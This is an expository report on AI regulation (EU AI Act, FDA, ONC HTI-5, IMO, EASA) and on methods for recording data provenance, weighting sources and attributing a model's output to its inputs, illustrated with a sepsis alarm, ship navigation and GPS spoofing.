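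Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Most of the detail concerns documentation. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and limitations. They must also cover its ability to explain its output "where applicable" and specifications for its input data "when appropriate". A supplier could apparently comply by stating what data the model needs, without showing a nurse which data it received.

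Article 14, on human oversight, deals more directly with the operator. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", including detecting anomalies, interpreting the output, disregarding or overriding it, and stopping the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this is a weak requirement that a training slide might meet. The power to override applies to the output as a whole. The nurse at 03:15 could reject the score of 62, but nothing in the article entitles her to remove the respiratory rate and obtain the score of 31.

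A regulator could read Articles 13 and 14 more broadly, as together implying a duty to show the condition of the inputs, because it is hard to detect an anomaly or interpret a score without some information about them. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request technical standards from European standards bodies without undue delay, and those standards could state this duty explicitly. Until they do, a buyer who relies on the broader reading is taking a risk.

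The Act's logging rules mention data sources only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance. The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out a general duty to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also include the database the system searched and the input data that led to a match. The Act does not require similar records for a sepsis score or an emergency call.

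Article 15 requires suppliers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions, but overall accuracy reveals little about performance when one source fails, as the loose electrode example showed. The European Commission's *Article 15* page shows that the article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests redundancy and backup plans as ways to achieve this. A model that automatically rejected an impossible respiratory rate would fit this requirement well.

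It is unclear how much of this will apply to medical devices. The law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products and duties. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a proposal that would go further and exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could later restore some of them. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the Omnibus negotiators kept parallel requirements under the Act and device law.

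The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons, which include the EU treaties and the role of public international law in defence. Articles 12 to 15 would therefore not apply to a European version of Maven built only for armed forces.

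### American rules for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page lists its current guidance on that exemption as final. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software meeting all the statutory criteria is not a device; the FDA regulates the rest.

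One statutory criterion, set out in FDA guidance (FDA, 2026), is that the software's purposes must include enabling a health professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations". The intention must be that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Some of FDA's recommendations for passing this test concern documentation. The law firm Frier Levitt lists the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A National Law Review commentary adds that, for individual outputs, the software should give the professional relevant information about the patient and other known and unknown factors. Unknowns could include a missing blood count or a lactate level that nobody had measured for 20 hours.

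The ward alarm would probably still fail the test. When FDA judges whether a clinician can independently review a recommendation, it considers how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates, according to another National Law Review analysis. A nurse with ten minutes to act is unlikely to have time for independent review. The alarm would then be a device, and FDA could examine its safety and effectiveness in other ways, but the supplier would no longer have this reason to show her the basis for each score. The test therefore gives suppliers the strongest incentive to explain their outputs when the operator has plenty of time.

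A separate set of American rules uses the term "source attributes" for information that mostly describes a decision tool and its origin, rather than the data sources discussed here. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for health-record software, created the current list in its HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes such as the tool's developer, funding, intended use and descriptions of its training and test data. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version by direct display, by drilling down or through a link. The attributes gave hospitals a standard way to learn what data a model had trained on, but none would have identified the laboratory result that lowered a particular patient's score.

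A proposed rule, HTI-5, published in December 2025, would end that duty as part of cutting back the certification programme (Federal Register, 2025). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* describes the proposal as intended to reduce burdens and costs, and to "fully remove" the requirements for AI "model cards", the summaries containing the source attributes. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked to keep the decision-support rules unchanged.

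ONC's final rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective on 28 December, removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 ONC had proposed to remove. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), it still removes every source-attribute requirement, along with the duty on developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) gives the government's estimate of the savings from the whole rule as more than $1.5 billion. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers that they may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination laws. Of these, a hospital can write only the contract itself.

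### Weapons, ships and aircraft

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, traceability, calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, applies the principles to weapons that use AI. It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives feedback on the system's status, and that has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Status could include the condition of a data source, but the directive does not specify this. The directive covers weapon systems, and software that helps officers draw up a target list may not count as one. The interface rules might therefore not apply to Maven, even though its recommendations can lead to a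 missile strike.

Shipping has much more specific rules, though they concern conventional automation. In 2007 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted revised performance standards for integrated navigation systems in Resolution MSC.252(83). Under these standards, the system should compare data from independent sensors where they are available. It should show which sources it is comparing, warn the crew if the check fails or is impossible, and keep unverified data out of automatic control. The crew should also be able to select sensors manually and exclude one from automatic selection. The Royal Majesty's bridge had no such automatic comparison.

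These rules would be harder to apply in a hospital. Two navigation receivers measure the same thing, so a large difference between them means that at least one is wrong. The ward alarm's sources mostly measure different things, so a fast heart rate and a normal lactate level may both be accurate. Measuring influence is also less necessary under the navigation standards, because a crew that knows which receiver supplies the position already knows most of what it needs. The operator of a model that blends dozens of inputs cannot judge their influence just by knowing which ones it uses.

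The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper proposes that applicants for approval monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions the system was designed for, indicate how reliable each output is, and time explanations to suit the urgency of the task. An explanation could meet these objectives without showing how much each data source influenced the output. The paper is not legally binding, and in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

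The AI Act will affect aircraft mainly through aviation law. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. That wording leaves the Commission room to decide what a cockpit display must show.

### What the buyer has to write down

The table matches each of the seven requirements with the nearest provision in these texts.

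| Requirement | Nearest provision | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sources used and missing | FDA's test of independent review | Any equivalent duty on software that fails the test and becomes a device |
| Age and status | IMO's checks on sensor data | An explicit duty to show a clinician how old each input is |
| Influence, with its error | EASA's objectives on explanation | A figure for each source, and the error in that figure |
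| Warning about an influential source | IMO's warning when a comparison fails | A link between the warning and the source's effect on the output |
| Exclusion or reweighting | IMO's manual selection of sensors | Changing a source's weight, and any control over sources in clinical software |
| Log | Article 12 of the AI Act | The sources behind each output, except in biometric identification |
| Proof of better decisions | Article 15's declared accuracy | A comparison of operators' decisions with and without the features |

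The gap is widest in the third row, because none of these provisions expressly requires a system to show how much each source changed an individual output, or how wrong that figure might be. One defence of the omission is that legislators should not require a measurement whose methods are still unsettled, since suppliers might then display unreliable numbers. A buyer can deal with this by asking for the figure only where the supplier can state its error, and by naming the decisions it has to support.

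The buyer also has to decide who is responsible for each requirement. In the Maven case, Palantir and some Centcom staff had different ideas about who would catch stale records. The contract for the ward alarm should name who sets the six-hour limit on lactate results, who checks that the message still works after the laboratory changes its codes, and who is accountable when it fails.

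## Recording each source's condition and working out the weight it deserves

A system can show that a lactate result is 20 hours old only if someone recorded when the nurse drew the blood. The laboratory also logs when it finishes the analysis, and the model logs when the result arrives. Software that keeps only the arrival time will make an old sample look fresh whenever a result arrives late.

### Seven entries for each source

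A useful record has seven entries. The table shows them, with invented details, for the respiratory rate that set off the ward alarm at 03:15.

| Entry | Respiratory rate of 32 | Mistake the entry could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Chest electrodes, bed 12 | Using another patient's reading |
| Collection time | 03:14 | Treating an old reading as current |
| Processing | Average over 60 seconds, no values filled in | Mistaking a default, such as "room air", for a measurement |
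| Status flags | None | Trusting a reading that the monitor has marked as doubtful |
| Known error | Usually within 2 breaths a minute | Giving a rough instrument as much weight as a precise one |
| Population covered | Adults lying still | Applying the error figure to patients unlike those in the test |
| Copied or derived from | Nothing | Counting one reading twice |

The nurse can't tell from the status entry that an electrode is loose, but the population entry shows that the manufacturer tested the sensor on people lying still. The note from 01:00 describes this man as restless, so the stated error may not apply to him.

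For a database record, the collection time should be when someone last checked the fact itself. A record can get a new date in each system it passes through, even though the building it describes is now used for something else. For training data, the population entry should list the hospitals, years and kinds of patient the data came from.

### Following a number back to its origin

These entries are useful only if they stay with the data when it passes from one supplier's product to the next, which is where the Royal Majesty's "invalid" marker lost its effect. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard that gives different systems a common way to describe where data came from. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a reading or a document. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some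 responsibility for what happened.

Suppose an assistant copies the figure of 32 from the monitor into the nursing notes. In the standard's terms, the reading and the note are entities, the copying is an activity and the assistant is an agent. The activity used the reading and generated the note, and a further link marks the note as derived from the reading. A program that traces these links back from the note and from the monitor's data will reach the same electrode both times, so it can treat the two figures as one piece of evidence.

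The W3C standard distinguishes between using something and deriving something from it. In its example, a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the picture does not derive from it. Likewise, a log may correctly record that the ward alarm used a white cell count even though the count made no difference to the score. The standard does not specify how to decide whether a derivation exists.

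The standard also covers the provenance of provenance, meaning who wrote the history and when. That matters if a contractor reconstructs a database's origins years later. The software library prov lists support for another relation, which records that something invalidated an entity. A hospital could use this relation to withdraw a swapped blood sample and everything calculated from it.

Provenance has two large gaps. First, it doesn't show whether the data is good, so a faulty thermometer can have a flawless history. Second, it includes a link only if a person or system recorded one. An assistant who reads a number off a screen and types it elsewhere leaves no digital trace of where it came from. Software could partly make up for this by treating a typed value as a copy whenever it matches a monitor reading from the previous few minutes, but it would sometimes discard a separate measurement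 that happened to match.

### Checking a sensor while it is running

Engineers use integrity monitoring to find out whether a sensor is working now. It tests readings against one another or against what is physically possible. A satellite-navigation receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate a position. With a fifth, it can repeat the calculation using different sets of four and check whether the answers agree. With a sixth, it can usually identify a faulty satellite and leave it out. Some hospital monitors can estimate breathing rate from the pulse sensor on a patient's finger as well as from chest electrodes. If the finger sensor gave 18 breaths per minute and the chest electrodes gave 32, the monitor could flag both readings until someone counted the patient's breaths.

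Such checks cover only the faults their designers had in mind. ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024), a notice from Australia's transport-safety investigator, describes the Rosco Poplar, a bulk carrier with three GPS units. In May 2022 one of them began giving wrong positions, probably because of an antenna fault. These appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their positions. The pilot had a portable unit but had not set it up to work independently of the ship's sensors.

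Several screens therefore showed the same wrong information. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef that vessels normally clear by about 1,500 metres. Then the pilot noticed a navigation light showing red, an alert sounded, and he turned the ship away. A traffic-services operator had seen an unusual grounding alert for the ship but judged it to be an error.

Comparing the three GPS units would probably have exposed the bad one, but comparing the chart with the radar could not, because both took their position from the same unit. Integrity monitoring therefore needs a provenance record to show which comparisons can expose a fault.

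### Grading human reports

Intelligence services can't detect a faulty informant automatically, so they grade reports by hand. Under the Admiralty system, which NATO also uses, a letter from A to F grades the source's reliability, based on its history, and a number from 1 to 6 grades the information's credibility, based on how well it fits with everything else the analyst knows. B2 means that the source is usually reliable and the report is probably true. An F means that the source's reliability can't be judged, and a 6 means the same for the information's credibility. NATO's 2003 definitions, which Dragos posted to a working group's forum, describe an A source as "tried and trusted". Officers are supposed to judge the source and the information separately, because a reliable source can be wrong and an unreliable one can be right.

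People who grade intelligence reports mostly don't rate the source's reliability (a letter) separately from the information's accuracy (a number). *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had a matching letter and number, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone accounted for 74%, so the grades did little to distinguish most reports from one another. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from the official answer about half the time when they graded the information, and a flow diagram meant to simplify the task did not help.

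Samet then asked 37 Army captains, twice over two weeks, what the grades meant to them. Only ten treated the letter and the number as independent. In one task, each captain had two reports about which of two camps the enemy would attack. One report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains followed the report with the better number about three-quarters of the time. On average, they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source about a 75% chance of being true, compared with 38% for an improbable report from a completely reliable source.

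The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combined grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains, but they disagreed about how far apart the grades were. "Possibly true" meant a 40% chance to one captain and an 80% chance to another, a sixfold difference in odds. Admiralty grades are therefore reasonable for deciding which reports to read first. They are poor inputs for a formula, because software that turns every "possibly true" into 0.6 would misrepresent what many of the graders meant.

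This study was small and is half a century old, 16 of its 37 captains had never used the scales before their course, and the reports had almost no content to judge. Analysts who know the details of a case may do better, though the field exercise suggests otherwise. Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, and 21 of the captains favoured a single scale. That would remove much of the ambiguity, but it would also discard the separate grade for the source. That grade is useful because, if an informant turns out to be a fabricator, analysts need to find every report that was trusted because of his reputation.

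The grades also don't expire, so a report that deserved an A1 in 2013 still has that grade in 2026 unless someone changes it.

### Sources that someone has falsified

A source's track record gives little protection against deliberate deception, and satellite navigation is the best-documented current example. *From Hormuz to the cockpit* (Kassas, 2026) distinguishes jamming, which drowns out the satellites' weak signals, from spoofing, which replaces them with counterfeits. A jammed receiver loses its position, so a well-designed system can report that the source is missing. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver appears to work normally while giving a false position.

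In March 2025, the UN's agencies for aviation (ICAO), shipping and telecommunications jointly expressed "grave concern" about both (ICAO, 2025). On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region, according to figures from the shipping-intelligence firm Windward cited in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Some ships' instruments placed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant. According to Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, early 2026 had the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record. The jamming continued into the third quarter, when Windward counted an average of 5,131 incidents a day worldwide, as reported in PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*.

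Very few of these incidents end in an accident. The director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, quoted in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, counted two groundings and one collision due to interference in 2025, at a total cost of about $100 million. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* attributes the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia in the Red Sea that year to spoofing that made the ship appear to jump hundreds of miles south. Small, gradual errors would be harder for a crew to notice than a jump that large, and harder to count.

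Deception undermines all three kinds of record. Past accuracy doesn't predict the error when an adversary chooses it. A receiver's internal check may pass because counterfeit signals can be consistent with one another. The provenance entry "GPS receiver, 03:14" correctly records the source and time even when the position is false. Extra receivers help little, since three on the same mast can all pick up the same counterfeit signals. Kassas explains that ships also broadcast the false position over AIS, creating "ghost ships" on the screens of other vessels and of authorities ashore.

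The better defence is a source that the same trick can't affect. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised mariners on 1 October 2026 to practise fixing their position by radar, by eye, by the stars and by dead reckoning, PortNews reports. Dead reckoning misled the officers of the Royal Majesty because they didn't know they were using it, but a crew that knows can use it as a rough check for the first hour or two after a suspicious jump in position.

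### Weighing two measurements of the same thing

Once a source has a record, a designer can start to work out its warranted weight. All inputs to the calculations below are illustrative.

Suppose a ship has two position fixes, one from satellites and one from radio transmitters on land. Fixes from each source are right on average but scatter around the true position. The standard deviation, σ, measures this scatter, and its square is the variance. In this example, σ is 10 metres for the satellite fix and 200 metres for the radio fix, and the errors are independent, meaning that knowing the size and direction of one doesn't help predict the other.

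If the blended position gives the satellite fix a weight w and the radio fix the remaining 1 − w, its variance is:

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

This is smallest when each fix has a weight in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, a rule known as inverse-variance weighting. For the satellite fix:

w = σ₂² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂²) = 40,000 ÷ 40,100 ≈ 99.75%

The radio fix gets the other 0.25%. This is the best possible blend while both instruments are working as described. Suppose the satellite fix is wrong by 31 km, about as far out as the Royal Majesty's position was, and nothing flags the fault. The blended position is then wrong by 0.9975 × 31 km, or about 30.9 km. The formula still gives the blend a standard deviation of just under 10 metres, so a display based on it would show the wrong position as precise.

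As an ingredient in the blend, the radio fix is almost worthless, since it reduces the standard deviation from 10 metres to 9.99. Its value lies in checking the satellite fix before any blending takes place. When both instruments work, the difference between them should have a standard deviation of about 200 metres:

√(10² + 200²) ≈ 200 m

A difference of 31 km is more than 150 times that, so any sensible check would catch it. If a designer removed the radio receiver because it had only 0.25% of the weight, the system would lose its best protection against the largest error.

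If the system raises an alarm only when the two fixes differ by more than 600 metres, it will usually miss a satellite error of 500 metres, and nearly all of that error will reach the blended position. When the two sources disagree, the system also needs a third source or a reliable status flag to identify which one is wrong.

### When the errors are related

Two instruments often go wrong together. A patient's movement can disturb both the chest electrodes and the finger sensor, and one stretch of bad weather can affect two radio receivers. The correlation ρ describes how closely the errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors in perfect step. The best weight for the first source becomes:

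w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The variance of the blend becomes:

σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Two satellite receivers that each have a standard deviation of 10 metres get a weight of 50% each whatever the correlation between their errors, but the correlation determines how much the second receiver adds. If the errors are independent, averaging the two readings cuts the standard deviation to 7.1 metres. At a correlation of 0.9, it falls only to 9.7 metres, so the second receiver adds almost nothing. A system that assumes independence would display 7.1 metres in both cases.

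The formula can also give the poorer source a negative weight. With standard deviations of 10 and 200 metres, this happens when ρ exceeds 0.05. The negative weight is mathematically sound, because subtracting a little of the poorer source cancels some of the error the two sources share. But this requires an accurate value of ρ, which designers seldom have, so setting the weight to zero is usually safer.

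### Evidence for a yes-or-no question

Each of the ward alarm's sources provides evidence for or against sepsis, and averaging them makes no sense. The likelihood ratio measures how strong each piece of evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence in a patient with sepsis divided by the probability of seeing it in a patient without sepsis. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not change the probability of sepsis, and a ratio below 1 counts against sepsis.

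Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have sepsis. The odds are then 1 to 9. Suppose also that the vital signs have a ratio of 4 and the nursing notes a ratio of 3. To combine them, multiply the odds by each ratio:

(1 ÷ 9) × 4 × 3 ≈ 1.33

Odds of 1.33 to 1 correspond to a probability of 57%. This estimate is valid only if the vital signs and the notes are independent among patients with sepsis, and also among patients without it.

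Next, a doctor reads the notes and orders antibiotics. In past records, such orders were five times as common among patients with sepsis, so the software applies a ratio of 5:

(1 ÷ 9) × 4 × 3 × 5 ≈ 6.67

The probability rises to 87%, but only because the calculation has counted the notes twice.

Among patients whose notes are alike, the correct ratio for the order is how much more common antibiotic orders are in those with sepsis than in those without it. If the doctor acted on the notes alone, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 57%. If she also examined the patient and saw mottled skin, her order carries some new information. A ratio of 1.5 would then raise the probability to 67%. A hospital can estimate this ratio if it has enough past cases and records of what the doctor had seen when she wrote each order.

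Missing data need the same care. The woman's renamed lactate test never reached the model, so the model has no evidence either way and her ratio for lactate should be 1. Software that fills the gap with a typical normal value in effect applies a ratio below 1.

### Labels that go out of date

Some data are correct when someone records them and become wrong later. If a fixed proportion of sites changes use each year, the chance that a label still holds is:

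exp(−rate × time)

Here exp is the exponential function. At a rate of 5% a year, the probability that a ten-year-old label is still correct is exp(−0.5), or about 61%. Out of 1,000 such labels, about 390 would be wrong, and the formula can't be used to tell which. The formula assumes that every label was right at the start, that the rate never varies and that no site changes back.

Solving the formula for time shows how often someone needs to recheck a record. At 5% a year, the chance that a label still holds falls below 99% after about ten weeks and below 95% after about a year. The rate matters at least as much as the age. A ten-year-old label is still 90% likely to hold at 1% a year, but only 37% likely at 10% a year. One age limit for every record would therefore produce many warnings about bunkers and too few about buildings on a busy street.

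Evidence about a particular site can matter more than the age of its label. A ten-year-old label of "barracks" might have a 61% chance of being right. If an analyst then makes a remark that is ten times as likely when the building has changed use as when it hasn't, the odds that the label is right fall from 1.54 to 0.154, and the probability falls to 13%. The unlinked remarks about the Minab school were evidence of this kind.

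Measurements that drift, such as lactate levels, need a different treatment because they become inaccurate gradually. One simple method adds a fixed amount to the variance for every hour since the sample. If a fresh result has a variance of 0.01 and each hour adds 0.04, the variance after 20 hours is 0.81, and the standard deviation has grown from 0.1 to 0.9 mmol/L. The woman recovering from her kidney operation had a reading of 1.1 at 06:00, so a current level above 2 wouldn't be very surprising. Inverse-variance weighting would give a fresh result 81 times the weight of the old one.

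### Error rates that nobody knows

All these formulas depend on error rates, and the rates for serious faults are usually the least certain. The earlier satellite fix had a standard deviation of 10 metres. If one fix in 1,000 were wrong by 31 km, as often in one direction as the other, the overall standard deviation would rise to about 980 metres and the satellite's best fixed weight would fall from 99.75% to 4%.

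A weight of 4% largely ignores an excellent position when the receiver is working, while 99.75% puts the ship on a shoal if the receiver fails. The sensible weight depends on whether the receiver is working now, so a status flag can matter more than a better estimate of average error. Testing alone is unlikely to establish the failure rate. A hospital that checks 300 readings and finds no faults can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

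Figures also stop applying when conditions change. A ratio of 5 for antibiotic orders might come from medical wards, where doctors order them when they suspect infection. On a surgical ward where every patient, like the man with the loose electrode, has an order for preventive antibiotics, the order is equally common with and without sepsis, so its ratio is 1.

A model trained on thousands of past cases can learn how much each source should count, including where sources overlap. If antibiotic orders in the training data mostly repeated what was in the notes, a well-built model will have learned to add little for them. A supplier could argue that this makes it unnecessary to record each source's condition and work out its weight separately, and for ordinary cases that is a good argument. But the training data mixed working sensors with broken ones, and medical wards with surgical ones. The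 model can adjust for the state of an electrode or the reason for an order only if its inputs include that information.

Designers who lack a firm number can try a range. If the antibiotic order's ratio is between 1 and 5, the probability of sepsis is between 57% and 87%. A hospital that starts treatment at 50% would treat the patient either way, so it doesn't need to know why the doctor wrote the order. A hospital that starts at 70% has to find out, because its decision depends on where in that range the probability falls.

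## Measuring how much each live input changed the output

Knowing how much weight a source deserves helps little unless someone can also find out how much it affected the score on the screen. Most methods for measuring this remove or alter a source, run the model again and compare the results. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) classifies them by three choices: how they remove an input, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise each input's effect. Different choices can give very different figures for the same source and patient, so a supplier who quotes a figure should state all three.

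### Removing one source at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out ablation, which removes each source in turn:

influence of a source = output with all sources − output without that source

This takes one run for the full output and one more for each source, so the ward alarm, with four sources, needs five runs.

For the nurse, whether the phone rings can matter more than how much the score changes. Correcting the loose electrode's reading lowers the score from 62 to 31 and silences the phone, but an equal fall from 95 to 64 would leave it ringing. *Loud or Silent?* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI that takes several kinds of input, measures the average error and also counts how often dropping an input flips a clinical decision.

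### Shuffling a source across many patients

Permutation measures how much a source matters on average. A tester takes, say, 1,000 past cases, shuffles the respiratory rates so that each patient gets somebody else's, then runs the model and records how far its accuracy falls. A large fall means the model relies on respiratory rate to predict outcomes. This helps a buyer decide which sensors to maintain most carefully, but it can't show a nurse whether a loose electrode caused a particular alarm.

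A source can matter for one output and hardly at all for another. In *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026), researchers removed whole groups of inputs. Removing measurements of brain structure lowered AUROC by 0.099 for diagnosis but by only 0.016 for predicting progression. Removing cognitive tests lowered AUROC for progression the most, by 0.062. The researchers also shuffled inputs (permutation), and they caution that removal and shuffling measure different kinds of dependence. In one analysis, AUROC rose after they disturbed the family-history data, which could reflect overlap with other inputs or chance.

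### Measuring the slope

Gradient methods measure how steeply the output rises or falls when an input changes slightly. Suppose the ward alarm adds no points for respiratory rates up to 18, 3.1 points for each extra breath between 18 and 28, and nothing more above 28. The faulty reading of 32 then contributes 31 points, but the slope at 32 is zero because readings of 31 and 33 would give the same score. A nurse who took that zero as the reading's influence would wrongly conclude that it had not caused the alert on her phone.

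A method named Integrated Gradients avoids this error by averaging the slope between a reference value and the actual one, then multiplying by the distance between them. From 18 to 32, the slope is 3.1 for the first 10 breaths and zero for the last 4:

(32 − 18) × (10 × 3.1 + 4 × 0) ÷ 14 = 31

Gradients are quick to compute for a neural network, because one backward calculation gives the slope for every input. But they require access to the model's internals and an output that changes smoothly. Wong and colleagues describe the second version of Epic's sepsis model as gradient-boosted trees, which consist of many yes-or-no splits. Despite their name, such models don't have useful gradients for this test, because their output changes in jumps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

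### Sharing the credit between sources

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the sources could join the calculation:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of sources, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out source i. |S| is the number of sources in S, and v(S) is the output when the model has only those sources. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. The values for all sources add up to the difference between the output with all sources and the output with none.

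A ship's engine room has two gas detectors, A and B, and an alarm that orders the crew out. Both detectors report gas and the alarm sounds. The table shows the results for two possible designs, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for silence.

| | Either detector is enough | The alarm needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither detector | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Output with B alone | 1 | 0 |
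| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Influence of each by ablation | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

Each detector's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders of joining. If either detector is enough to trigger the alarm, the first to join contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If the alarm needs both, the second contributes 1 and the first contributes 0. Each detector joins first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is one half under both designs.

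An engineer who knows only these figures could misread any of them. When either detector is enough to trigger the alarm, ablation gives both a score of zero, and the engineer could conclude that neither contributed to the alarm, even though both found gas. The engineer might also take A's Shapley value of one half to mean that a fault in A would halve the case for leaving, but the alarm would still sound without A.

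When the alarm needs both detectors, ablation credits each with the whole effect. The engineer might think that he has two sufficient reasons to evacuate and that a fault in one detector wouldn't matter, but losing either would prevent the alarm. Shapley values split the credit equally, which wrongly suggests that half of the alarm would survive the loss of a detector.

The missing information is the interaction between the detectors:

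interaction = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction between two detectors is −1 if either is enough to trigger the alarm and +1 if the alarm needs both. A negative value means that the sources can replace each other, and a positive value means that they work only together. A report of source influence should include the large interactions, preferably in words, such as "either detector alone would trigger this alarm".

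Real sources usually lie between these extremes. *Loud or Silent?* includes a test on 225 cases with heart ultrasound, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and simulated laboratory results. The average error was 9.7 with ultrasound alone, 12.9 with the ECG alone and 13.4 with laboratory results alone. How much the ECG helped depended on which source it was combined with. Adding it to the laboratory results cut the error by 2.1, to 11.3, but adding it to the ultrasound cut the error by only about 1.4. The researchers built a known order of importance into this test, so it shows that the method can recover that order, but it doesn't show what figures hospitals should expect.

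### The number of runs

Computing exact Shapley values requires the output for every possible combination of sources. With n sources there are 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional source doubles the work.

| Sources | Ablation | Ablation of single sources and pairs | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 runs | 11 runs | 16 runs |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 31 | 466 | About 1.07 billion |

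If one run takes a millisecond, computing exact values takes about 17 minutes for 20 sources and 12 days for 30. The usual remedy is to sample the orders at random. With 20 sources, 100 random orders take about 2,000 runs, or two seconds. If a source's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging over 100 orders gives a standard error of 1 point, which the supplier can show on the display.

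Another remedy is to group the inputs. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports 66 features in the second version of Epic's sepsis model, far too many for an exact calculation. Grouping them into four data sources would reduce the calculation to 16 runs. *groupShapley* (2021) develops this approach, giving each group of features one value.

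Grouping inputs changes how much credit each source gets, as well as how much computation is needed. Suppose the engine room has three detectors, A, B and C, any of which can trigger the alarm, and all three detect gas. Each has a Shapley value of one third. If B and C belong to one instrument, adding their values gives that instrument two thirds of the credit, but treating it as a single source gives it one half. A supplier could therefore make a source look more important by splitting it into more inputs, without changing the model's behaviour. The buyer should fix the groups in advance. Sensors that share a cable or an electrode usually belong in the same group.

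### What takes the place of a missing source

Few models can run with an input missing, so something has to replace it. The table shows four replacements for the faulty respiratory rate, using the scoring rule above. The score in the last row is an assumption because it depends on what the model learned from patients without a reading.

| Replacement for the reading of 32 | Score | Apparent influence |
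|---|---|---|
| The patient's true rate, 18 | 31 | 31 points |
| The ward's average rate, 20 | 37 | 25 |
| Rates sampled from five other patients (12, 16, 18, 24 and 30), averaging the scores | 41 | 21 |
| A trained "missing" value | 44 | 18 |

The five sampled rates also average 20, but their scores average 41 instead of 37 because the model's score doesn't change by the same amount with each extra breath. With an alarm threshold of 40, the choice of replacement determines whether the reading seems to have made the phone ring.

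Each row suits a different purpose. The true rate shows what the fault did to this patient's score, but using it requires someone to count his breaths first. The "missing" value shows what the system would have done with the monitor unplugged. The average and the sample compare him with other patients, which is more useful for studying the model than for making decisions about him.

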